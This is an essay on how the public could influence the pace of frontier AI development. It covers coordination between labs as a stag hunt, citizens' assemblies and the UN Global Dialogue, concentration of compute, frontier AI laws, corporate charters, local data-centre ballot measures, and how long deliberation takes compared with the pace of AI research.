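On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to improve more slowly. He also promised to give independent evaluators continuing access to the company's systems, similar to what employees have. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and made the same promise. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also called on the US government to support an international slowdown.

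Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that such agreement cannot end the race by itself. Companies compete with each other, and so do the American and Chinese governments. The race between governments gives companies an excuse for their own, because American companies and officials can oppose binding rules by saying that China would win.

Landemore and Tang think this competition is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others would then go hungry. They all prefer the stag, so they leave only if they expect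 someone else to. In AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country can gain by racing.

A simple example with two developers shows how much depends on trust. The numbers are invented and measure how good each outcome is for the developer choosing.

| The developer's choice | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
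| Race, in the stag hunt | 3 | 3 |
| Race, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |

In the stag hunt, let p be the probability that the rival paces. Pacing is worth 4p on average, while racing is always worth 3. Pacing is therefore the better choice only if

4p > 3, or p > 0.75.

A developer that puts the probability at 70% expects a payoff of 2.8 from pacing, so it races. At 80% it expects 3.2, so it paces. Its aims are the same in both cases, but greater confidence in the rival changes its choice. A witness that both developers trust could provide that confidence.

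More rivals make this harder. If a developer has five rivals and a single racer spoils the result, it must be more than 75% sure that all five will pace. If the five decide independently, each must be about 94% likely to pace, because 0.944⁵ is about 0.75. A developer needs less confidence if it thinks a race is dangerous for everyone. If the payoff from racing were 3 against a rival that paces but only 1 against a rival that also races, pacing would be the better choice in the two-player game once p passed 50%.

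The argument fails if racing alone pays 5. Racing then pays 1 more than pacing when the rival paces and 3 more when the rival races, so a developer does better by racing however much it trusts its rival. Both developers race and get 3 each, although they would have got 4 each by pacing. Even if a witness proved that the rival was keeping its promise, the developer would still gain by breaking its own. If somebody imposed a penalty of 2 for racing alone, that payoff would fall back to 3 and the game would again be a stag hunt.

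Developers also face the choice again with each new model, so the threat that rivals will race next time may deter a developer from breaking an agreement now. But this works only if a lead is temporary. A developer that expects its next model to speed up all its later research may think getting ahead once is enough.

The dispute is therefore about how much developers and governments value a lead. Landemore and Tang say that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely has little reason to agree. The statements by Amodei and Altman fit the stag hunt, but such statements are easy to make, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that pausing could leave it behind competitors. A government might also value a military lead more than a company values a commercial one, in which case the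 companies could be in a stag hunt while their governments are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Even in a stag hunt, where everyone does best if all cooperate, each party needs someone credible to confirm that the others are cooperating. Landemore and Tang point out that the labs choose their own evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival company has little reason to trust the findings and a rival government has even less. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

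Assembly members chosen by lot from many countries would have no stake in one company's success, and neither Washington nor Beijing could easily dismiss them as the other's agents. But they could not detect a secret training run, so they would have to rely on inspectors with access to data centres. The promises of September 2026 came from two American companies. The assembly could judge whether the inspectors' evidence was good enough and whether the thresholds were acceptable. In the example, p would rise mainly because of the inspectors.

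### The Citizens' Track and the United Nations

A third group of proposals would connect public deliberation to existing international meetings. In 2025 the UN created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. An article in Tech Policy Press noted that this copied the arrangements for climate change, where organisers were also experimenting with direct input from citizens. For the COP30 climate summit in Brazil, a Global Citizens' Assembly brought together 100 people chosen by lot, who spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject.

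Davies and colleagues apply this idea to AI in their white paper, which proposed "docking points" for public deliberation. They ask leaders to create those points, funders to pay for local assemblies and the organisations that link them, and practitioners to produce good material for participants. They aim for policies and models that better reflect what people want, more control for communities over AI in their own lives, and ways to hold decision-makers to account.

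The campaign's requests to the first Dialogue appear in Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- The scientific panel should fill gaps in the evidence on public attitudes, and the Dialogue should display the results of earlier public deliberations.
- The Dialogue should name questions that need wider discussion and invite assemblies around the world to report back in 2027.
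- Affected communities should help to check whether governments and companies keep the commitments they make there.
- Civil society groups should get help with obstacles such as travel costs and visas.

Above all, the campaign wanted a mandate to make public participation a permanent part of later Dialogues. It argued that people would organise discussions themselves if they knew somebody would listen, and it did not expect the UN to run all the assemblies. It gave the example of British schools, where more than 1,000 students discussed generative AI over six weeks in 2025, in classroom dialogues that the Department for Education had commissioned. The government then changed its standards for AI in schools.

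These requests cover AI policy in general. The one closest to frontier research is for human oversight to extend to design decisions, before a system reaches the public. The track would let the public's view on pace reach governments, but it would not give them a reason to act on it.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. It had received 1,532 written submissions, and it was not a negotiation. Afterwards the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary that named four areas of emerging agreement:

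1. AI has great promise, provided governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and countries build the capacity to use it.
2. Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit, and closing them needs investment and cooperation.
3. Governments and companies must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so the world needs more cooperation and "multistakeholder engagement".

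None of the four points mentions a citizens' track or the pace of development. The last comes closest to what the campaign wanted, but the UN's list of stakeholders consists of companies, universities, technical bodies and civil society organisations, which leaves out people chosen by lot. Stronger wording would not have obliged anyone to act, because the summary contains only the co-chairs' own observations.

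The campaign continued on July 8, when 180 people met at the UN's Geneva offices. Part of the meeting was spent designing a Citizens' Track, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*. The attendees included 70 people from civil society, 19 from governments and 17 from industry, according to the organization's *Report Launch*. At the end of July, Davies and colleagues published recommendations for the next Dialogue, and in September they held workshops on a toolkit for community assemblies. The second Dialogue will take place in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. In October 2026 the UN appointed new co-chairs for it, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, whom the campaign will need to persuade.

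A seat at the Dialogue might still not reach the people the campaign has in mind. In *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit*, Chagas (2026) argues that it reaches organisations able to take part in international processes, but not poor families in Albuquerque who learn about technology at the library, or quilombola communities (founded by people who escaped slavery) in Rio de Janeiro, who associate AI with surveillance. She recommends working through people these communities already trust, such as teachers and health workers. A civic lottery has the same problem, since people who distrust the organisers tend to ignore the invitation. In its submission, the campaign also recommends working with community organisations and warns against relying on digital methods alone.

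### Pacing by companies and evaluators

Some people who want a slower pace see no need for a new public body. Amodei and Altman promised an arrangement in which evaluators would work inside the companies and report their findings. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying of an effective slowdown that "we think that would likely be a good thing".

Evaluators can examine unreleased models and confidential failures that a company would not show to a public panel. A company can also act on their findings quickly, as OpenAI did when it paused training in August 2026. But evaluators can only say whether a model exceeds a given level of risk. Someone else must decide what level is acceptable and how much benefit would justify it, and for now the companies do. Amodei also mentioned "democratic coordination" on shared safety limits, which could give the public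 a part in setting them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is scornful of vague promises of democracy. His *Being Against Handoverism* argues that most AI companies know people do not want to hand control of the world to AI systems, have no better plan, and talk about "doing something democratic" in the hope that a solution will appear. The only plan he finds less bad is not to build superintelligent AI. A company could address his criticism by saying which decision it would put to the public, when, and what it would do with the answer.

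### A ban by law, or no slowdown

In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves, and urged the industry to change course. The US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded that action "can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*. She called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer, had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. The campaign group ControlAI, which produced *Superintelligent AI*, also wants a ban.

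Scott (2026) reports in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* that Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher who opposes the race, published an open letter asking employees of frontier companies to consider leaving.

Supporters of a legislated ban can argue that the public already has representatives. Congress can pass a law that binds companies, which no citizens' assembly can do, and voters can remove members who get it wrong. But Congress could repeal the ban by an ordinary vote, perhaps after heavy lobbying and without consulting the public. A law could combine the two approaches by prohibiting certain training runs immediately and requiring an assembly, a referendum or both before a later Congress lifted the prohibition. A future Congress could still remove that requirement, but it would have to do so openly. An American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue,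 so it would not solve the problem of trust between countries.

People who want no slowdown mainly argue that if a rival country will race in any case, slowing down gives up the lead and may not make anyone safer. Delay also has drawbacks, such as medical treatments arriving later. People who hold this view could fairly object to an assembly that must decide how to slow AI down, because that question assumes AI should be slowed down. A fair assembly would hear their case and could choose the present pace or a faster one.

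Observer offers a precedent that may reassure them. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was divided over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genes from different species. The city set up a review board of residents, including a public health nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board let the research proceed under safeguards much like those that scientists had recommended at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Biotechnology companies later gathered in Cambridge, and the article attributes this to the city's clear rules.

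The nearby universities probably also contributed a good deal to that, so the case is weak evidence that rules attract industry. It is better evidence that residents can review frightening research without stopping it, as the participants in the SPICE workshops did. The comparison is harder to extend to AI because Cambridge residents were arguing about a particular laboratory that they would live beside, while the risks of a frontier model extend far beyond the town that hosts the data centre.

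### Critics of citizens' assemblies on AI

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes the most direct criticism of these proposals. It argues that research on AI and democracy, including Landemore's, concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation. Mini-publics disperse after they meet, and the paper holds that democracy depends more on lasting publics, such as people who keep organising around a shared interest, and on how they influence collective decisions. On this view, researchers should ask whether AI will strengthen or weaken those publics.

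The geoengineering cases partly support this criticism. The Saami Council, which helped to delay Harvard's balloon flight, could write letters, find allies and keep objecting, whereas the SPICE workshop participants dispersed after two days. A global assembly on the pace of AI would have the same weakness if its members dispersed and a company then ignored them. However, lasting organisations speak mainly for their members, and companies can usually afford more lobbyists than the public can. An assembly could help by giving campaigners and politicians a considered public position to press for.

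A longer term of service is another possible answer. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 people, representative of the United States, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from a pool of candidates. Members would have time to question experts properly and to see what happened to their earlier decisions. But others, including frontier labs, would draft the candidate constitutions, and experts from government and industry would write the training material. The council would decide how models behave but would have no say over how fast companies develop them.

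One Project's *How to Make AI* argues that advice from an assembly is far too little. It proposes a Global AI Assembly as part of a much larger transfer of power to the public, which would set the rules for AI, share in the wealth it creates and hold governing stakes in powerful AI companies. Public owners could vote on a training run directly, without having to persuade a board. But they would also depend on the company's profits, and might be as reluctant as other shareholders to slow the company down.

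## Who could make a company or government wait for the public's view

A training run could start before a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI had finished discussing it. Britain's nanotechnology funder and NASA avoided this problem because they held the money, had asked the question themselves and could postpone their decisions until they had an answer. Nobody outside a frontier developer is in that position. Several public authorities have some power over training commitments, but they mostly use it to control risk, product releases or land use, not to decide what the research is for.

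### A few firms hold the compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute five frontier developers were using at that time, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Developer | Best estimate | Likely range (90%) |
|---|---|---|
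| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

With a million H100s, a developer could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, and Epoch AI thinks roughly half of it went to research and training in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, so each large run depends on a few suppliers as well as the developer.

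Most AI compute probably still goes to users other than the leading developers. But Epoch AI thinks those developers may take a much larger share within a few years, because their compute is growing faster than the world's total.

Governments own little of the compute. About 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 were for "sovereign AI", its term for projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. Even in those projects, companies seem to own most of the chips, according to Epoch AI. The compute is also concentrated in a few places. *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a Korea Times opinion piece by Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, puts the American share of world capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The parliament of a country like Kenya or Australia can regulate the AI products its citizens use, but it has no data centre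 of frontier chips to inspect.

Inside a company, the group that decides can be even smaller. At Anthropic, four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the founders' controlling vote, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

### Secrecy, investors and rivals

Outsiders who want to influence a training run must first learn that a developer is planning it. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over several years. The table gives a wide range for Google DeepMind because outsiders don't know how Google divides its compute among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other uses of AI. IBTimes UK noted that Anthropic blacked out its total computing commitments in its first public filing. Anthropic published the total a week later in an amended filing.

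Research priorities are even harder to see. Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose what the company spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic did say in a blog post that 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety in one sample week in July 2026. A mini-public choosing between a 5% and a 20% share for safety would need that figure for every developer, and for more than one week.

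Investors give companies a second reason not to wait for the public's view. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for $81.3 billion, the largest such sale on record. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), it had by then committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. The company told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. Some of its new shareholders, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft, also supply chips or computing power.

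Anthropic could still make these payments if it waited a month or two for a panel's advice. At the end of September, before the share sale, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice its commitments for the next year.

Fear of being overtaken is probably the bigger obstacle. thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but will slow down more broadly only if the whole industry does. He also notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI. Miailhe writes that nine of the 12 leading companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but that they move them as the race intensifies. A company that waited for the public while its rivals carried on would take the same risk as one that slowed down by itself, and it could also use the race between the United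 States and China as an excuse not to wait.

A promise to wait is therefore more credible if someone else can enforce it, ideally against all competitors at once. Four kinds of power come closest to doing this.

| Power | Who holds it | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on public compute and grants | Research funders, and governments that subsidise data centres | Research aims, but in very few frontier runs |
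| Frontier AI laws | The European Commission, and state authorities in the US | Risk and release |
| Company charters | Founders, directors and trustees, with attorneys general at certain moments | In principle any decision, in practice mainly control of the company and safety |
| Planning and grid approval | Local councils, voters, utilities and energy regulators | Land, electricity and who pays for them |

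### Conditions on public money and compute

A public funder can specify what its money is for, as EPSRC did with nanomedicine, and it can do the same with public computing power. In the United States, the National Science Foundation runs a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, including some that companies contribute. Britain has its own AI Research Resource. In both, researchers propose projects and reviewers decide which ones get computing time. A funder could easily ask a mini-public to compare several purposes for the next year's allocation before it invites applications.

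Publicly funded supercomputers are too small for the public's view on how to use them to affect the frontier much. Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. That is about 0.3% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of that year.

In 2025 the European Union announced a larger plan, to support up to five AI "gigafactories" as partnerships between governments and private companies. Each would have about 100,000 advanced chips. Five would have about 500,000 in total, which is close to what the smaller developers in the table have, especially as newer chips do more work than an H100. Governments could write a condition into the contracts before they commit their share of the money. For example, any run that used more than a tenth of a gigafactory for a month would need a published purpose and a reply to a mini-public's advice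 on it.

The condition would bind only developers that wanted to use the gigafactory. A developer that disliked it could rent compute from Amazon or Google instead, so a strict condition might leave the gigafactory to universities and smaller firms. A condition on public compute can therefore show that this kind of deliberation works and shape the research that uses the compute, but it cannot make OpenAI wait.

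### Frontier AI laws

Laws can bind companies that take no public money. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them, and it can require them to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

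The Act also contains something close to the trigger a stage gate would need. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that a model will reach it. Because companies plan large runs in advance, that notice can arrive before training has finished. But the developer does not have to wait for an answer, and the notice concerns the model's scale, not its purpose. The Act exempts research on models that a company has not yet put on the market or into service.

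California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

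All three laws leave the choice of what to build to the company. A developer could announce that its next model will automate office work and do nothing for medicine, and it would comply as long as it managed the risks. None of the laws requires anyone to consult the public about a training run. Such a duty could be added to them, because they already define which developers are large enough to be covered and name an authority to receive their documents. A legislature could add a statement of purpose to the list of documents and require developers to publish it before training.

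### Charters and OpenAI's agreements with two states

A company's own governing rules can go further than any of these laws, since directors may consider whatever they like before they approve a training run. Public officials can influence those rules, as OpenAI's case shows. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and American states supervise the assets of charities, so it could restructure only if the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, did not object.

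OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice (2025), the company changed its plan after the two officials intervened. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the result, in which the nonprofit keeps control of a new public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose. Mondaq lists the main commitments to Delaware:

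- Only the nonprofit can appoint and remove the corporation's directors.
- The corporation must have the same mission as the nonprofit and put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests.
- The nonprofit keeps access to OpenAI's research, intellectual property and operational resources.
- The attorney general receives advance notice of major changes in governance.

The nonprofit's safety committee can also halt the release of a model. These constraints govern who controls OpenAI and how safe its products must be. OpenAI could claim that almost any training run serves its mission, which is that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity.

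Jennings also missed an opportunity in the negotiation to ask that OpenAI be required to consult a mini-public on research priorities and answer it in writing. Her review lasted more than a year, and OpenAI badly wanted a favorable outcome. Now that she has said she does not object, her office has less to bargain with, though the advance notice would give it another chance to negotiate if OpenAI restructured again.

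Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start, so no attorney general had the same power over it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The trustees could choose directors who would insist on hearing from the public before a large run. But thezvi thinks the trust looks suited to corporate governance rather than AI safety, and he points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh the interests of people their business affects, but only shareholders with a sizeable stake, not the people affected, can sue if they don't.

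The last thing that could make a company wait is its own promise. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anyone can now hold him to this, and it could lead Anthropic to delay a run. But the company will judge for itself when it is confident enough. Public opinion usually reaches a company as political pressure, so a promise to resist that pressure is a poor reason to expect the company to wait for the public's view.

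### A vote on a data centre in Piqua, Ohio

Data centres are the one part of a training commitment that local people can stop. On November 3, 2026, American voters decided at least 45 local ballot measures about them. Thornton and Ford report in *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres* that nearly all the results went against the industry. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about 430 voters, three-quarters of the total, voted down a measure meant to slow such projects.

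In Piqua, a small city in Ohio, the dispute began a year earlier, when the elected city commission approved a $1 billion data centre for Meta, one of the five frontier developers in the table, on 600 acres of city land. WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026) reports that an emergency vote let the commissioners skip the usual three readings. The city had a rule that would have made its government wait, but the commissioners used an exception to get round it. In WVXU's *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (2026), one resident said it felt as if they had done it "sneakily".

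Residents put a city charter amendment on the ballot. It bans new data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts at their peak, and 67% voted for it. More than 70% also voted to recall three commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor.

The vote changed the law and the city's government, but it may not have stopped Meta's project, which is already under way. The city says it is unclear whether the amendment affects the project. Voters will consider another amendment to the same part of the charter in February 2027, according to WHIO-TV's *Changes coming to Piqua after elections* (2026).

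The ballot question wasn't about AI research either. Residents complained about water, electricity bills and how the commission had treated them. People could vote for the ban whether they wanted Meta to cure cancer with AI or to stop training models, and someone who dislikes AI but needs a construction job could vote against it. If Meta loses the site, it can train the same model for the same purpose on chips elsewhere. It is building a much bigger data centre in another part of Ohio.

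Many such votes together could affect the pace of AI. Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America's AI Boom* reports that OpenAI's senior leaders were discussing the morning after the election whether to lower expectations for their 2027 data-centre capacity. Brad Gerstner, who invests in AI companies, guessed that 25% to 35% of the next year's American construction was at risk. Earlier local bans suggest a smaller effect. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports, without giving a source, that more than 300 of them had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. Developers had 38 gigawatts due to open by 2027.

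If the votes do make compute scarce, companies will decide what to give up. They might postpone a training run, but they might equally offer customers less or cut research that earns nothing. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that safety research competes with model development for compute. A shortage could therefore leave safety research with less compute, which few people in Piqua would have wanted.

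The timing of a local decision also matters. Nearby Urbana adopted a moratorium and new zoning rules after a property developer, Thor Equities, had submitted plans for a data centre. The developer sued and has offered the city $50 million to settle if the project goes ahead. If the city keeps fighting and loses, it could owe more than $100 million in damages. Port Washington, Wisconsin, has tried to act earlier. After a dispute over a $15 billion site for OpenAI and Oracle, its residents voted in April 2026 to require a public vote before the city offers tax incentives to any project worth over $10 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Wisconsin Town Votes to Restrict Tax Incentives for OpenAI Data Center* (2026). The rule applies to future projects and may not stop the OpenAI and Oracle site.

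The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that imposes a ten-year ban on data centres using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can lift the ban sooner, which makes it similar to the proposed ban on superintelligence until the public agrees. Voters can evidently make a company wait for their consent, but in this case they did so over water, which a town can measure and has clear authority to protect.

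Regulators and utilities can similarly delay a data centre's grid connection and make the developer pay for it. Anthropic has promised to cover the full cost of the grid upgrades its data centres need. A utility has no authority to ask whether the electricity will train a medical model or one that is better at selling products, and most people would not want it to.

### Three governments that asked

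Government control of AI research wouldn't necessarily make public deliberation matter more, although these examples might suggest it would. Governments have asked the public about AI many times, but they don't always listen. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared open consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia. The researchers read the published responses, sorted the respondents into groups and looked for evidence that officials had used the responses.

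| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models with openly published weights | A national plan for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Open for replies | June 1 to August 4, 2023 | February 20 to March 27, 2024 | January 29 to February 6, 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Responses per million people | About 19 | About 1 | About 1.4 |
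| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of published responses | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% |
| Companies and the private sector | 24% | 9% | 25% |

In each country, far less than 0.01% of the population replied. Aaronson and Moreno mostly blame the governments, which relied on their own websites and did little to tell people they could take part. The American agency announced its consultation in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the government's official journal. It asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's ministry posted about its consultation on social media five days before the deadline, and one respondent had trouble finding the document under discussion.

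The people who replied were therefore unusual. In Colombia, nearly 80% claimed expertise in education, research or innovation, and only three of the 73 responses came from civil society organisations. Individuals sent most of the American replies, but a third of them were anonymous, so nobody can tell how well the replies represented the country. Australia made the most effort, also holding a virtual town hall with 345 participants and 11 smaller meetings with about 200 in all. During the consultation, a public inquiry reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, and the report may have encouraged people to respond.

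Very little seems to have changed after the public commented. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told the researchers that it had analysed the comments carefully and included relevant contributions, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes that came from the public. In the United States, the agency's head said it had "listened to concerns", but its report did not show how the comments had influenced it.

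Australia published a response in January 2024 that linked concerns to planned measures and cited specific submissions, including one from an anonymous individual. It set up a temporary expert group, which advised on safeguards until September of that year, and said it would consider a permanent body. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which at least let readers trace a comment to a decision, although that decision was to consult experts.

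The method also cannot always detect influence. Many anonymous Americans argued for open models, and the agency's report in July 2024 advised against restricting them for the time being. Because the report did not respond to the comments, outsiders cannot tell whether the commenters helped to persuade officials or the officials already held that view.

Three cases are too few to show how governments usually behave, and a well-run citizens' assembly might have received more attention than a web form. But the comparison suggests that public authority alone doesn't ensure that a government will act on the public's views. All three governments could have acted on what they heard, but nothing obliged them to do so or to explain why they hadn't. EPSRC was also free to ignore its public dialogue, but it had a particular call for proposals to write. Citizens seem to expect little from consultations.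 According to OECD figures that Aaronson and Moreno cite, only 32% of people in its member countries think it likely that their government would adopt opinions expressed in one.

### Owners, legislatures and a duty to respond

At the other extreme, a law could give a mini-public of 100 people the power to stop a training run. The company's owners could object that they had paid for the chips and broken no law. Legislators could object that voters had elected them, not the panel, to decide what the law should forbid. Nobody could vote the panel's members out for a mistake, and the people who lost from their decision would have no one to complain to.

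The owners' objection is weaker than it sounds in the case of a large company. People who buy Anthropic's ordinary shares cannot outvote the founders, and each founder can sell or give away up to 98% of the stock they held at the share sale before losing their part in that control. Ownership of the company and power over its research are already separate. Governments also routinely limit what owners may do with their property, for instance through drug approvals or planning law, but the owner can usually read the rules in advance. Thor Equities' lawsuit shows what can happen if a public body changes its mind after a company has spent money in reliance on the old rules. A panel that could veto any training run for any reason would be much less predictable than a zoning code.

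The objection based on elected authority is harder to dismiss. In Piqua, residents overruled their commissioners in a vote open to every elector. A mini-public has no such mandate, because the population did not choose its members or agree to accept their judgement. A legislature could pass a law giving a mini-public some of its own authority, and could later withdraw it. Even then, legislators might be using the mini-public to avoid a hard decision for which voters should hold them responsible.

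Most supporters of mini-publics ask for less than a veto. They want the body with the legal power to consider the panel's advice and answer it with reasons before acting. Owners and legislatures would stay in charge, but they would have to explain any disagreement publicly, which would give shareholders, journalists and voters a basis for judging them.

Some public bodies already have to give reasons when they reject recommendations. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a 2019 law set up a permanent citizens' council that chooses topics for citizens' assemblies. The regional parliament must discuss each assembly's recommendations with the assembly's members and give reasons for rejecting any. ARIA's chief executive has to explain any departure from the committee's advice on a geoengineering experiment.

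American law offers a stricter example. When a federal agency makes a binding rule, it must respond to significant comments, and a court can strike the rule down or send it back if it doesn't. That duty did not apply to the consultation that Aaronson and Moreno studied, because the agency was writing a report rather than a rule. Whether the government must answer the public therefore depends on the legal duty attached to the proceeding, not on officials' interest in hearing from people.

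A duty to respond would be easy to meet with a reply of little substance. OpenAI answered the public's ranking of AI risks in 2023 with two paragraphs that committed it to nothing new, and critics call that sort of exchange participation for show. To be useful, the duty would have to specify who must reply and by when, require them to accept or reject each recommendation separately, and bar the training run from starting until the reply is public. A court can check all of those things without deciding whether the company's reasons are good.

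Someone would still have to impose the duty on private developers, and the European Union and California are the most likely to do so because their laws already cover the largest ones. They would have to apply it to all of those developers at the same time, so that a company waiting for the public's view would know that its rivals under the same law were waiting too. California's law could not cover developers in China, and Europe's could cover them only if they wanted to sell there.

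## Whether deliberation can keep up with AI research

If a developer had to answer a mini-public before starting a training run, the run would have to wait for the process to finish. Most such processes take six or seven months from start to finish, according to Chwalisz. In that time, the lead in AI capabilities usually changes hands about four times. But developers order chips and build data centres a year or more before they train on them, so deliberation is too slow for some decisions and quick enough for others.

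### How long a public process takes

Meetings account for little of the six or seven months. Chwalisz examined 289 processes that ran between 1986 and 2019, in which members met for an average of 3.7 days spread over 6.6 weeks. Before the meetings, organisers had to write the briefing material and plan the programme, which took at least 12 weeks in about half the cases. Choosing members by a two-stage lottery took three to eight weeks. Twelve weeks of preparation, eight of recruitment and 6.6 of meetings come to just under 27 weeks, or about six months. Organisers can save some time by preparing and recruiting at the same time.

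Citizens' juries take five weeks on average from the first meeting to the last, while citizens' assemblies take 47. With 12 weeks of preparation, a typical assembly needs about 59 weeks to produce its report. The assembly average comes from only six cases, and an assembly can finish a single topic sooner. Ireland's parliament approved its assembly in July 2016, the members first met in October, and they voted on abortion the following April. The referendum took place in May 2018, 22 months after parliament's decision.

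The official response can take longer than the deliberation. In Melbourne in 2014, the residents who advised on the city's ten-year plan met six times over four months. The council accepted 10 of their 11 recommendations, but took another seven months to publish its final plan. Responses can also be faster, as when ARIA's chief executive answered his committee's advice on the Arctic sea ice experiments in nine days. Organisers can make a quick response easier. In France's Citizens' Convention on Climate of 2019–2020, legal experts helped members draft their proposals so that parliament could debate them directly.

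Cost is a much smaller obstacle than time. Česnulaitytė's *Key trends* puts the average cost of an assembly at about €1.82 million and a jury at about €66,600. Even an assembly would add only about 1% to the cost of one of the most expensive training runs.

### How fast the research moves

Epoch AI tracks which model scores highest on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. From then until June 2026, 17 other models took the lead, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. A public process of 26 or 30 weeks would span about four leads of that length, and a 59-week assembly would span more than eight.

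Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so some of these leads were longer in practice. The lead has kept changing since June. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that GPT-6 Astra was ahead in September with a score of 166. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken it with 174, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's scores.

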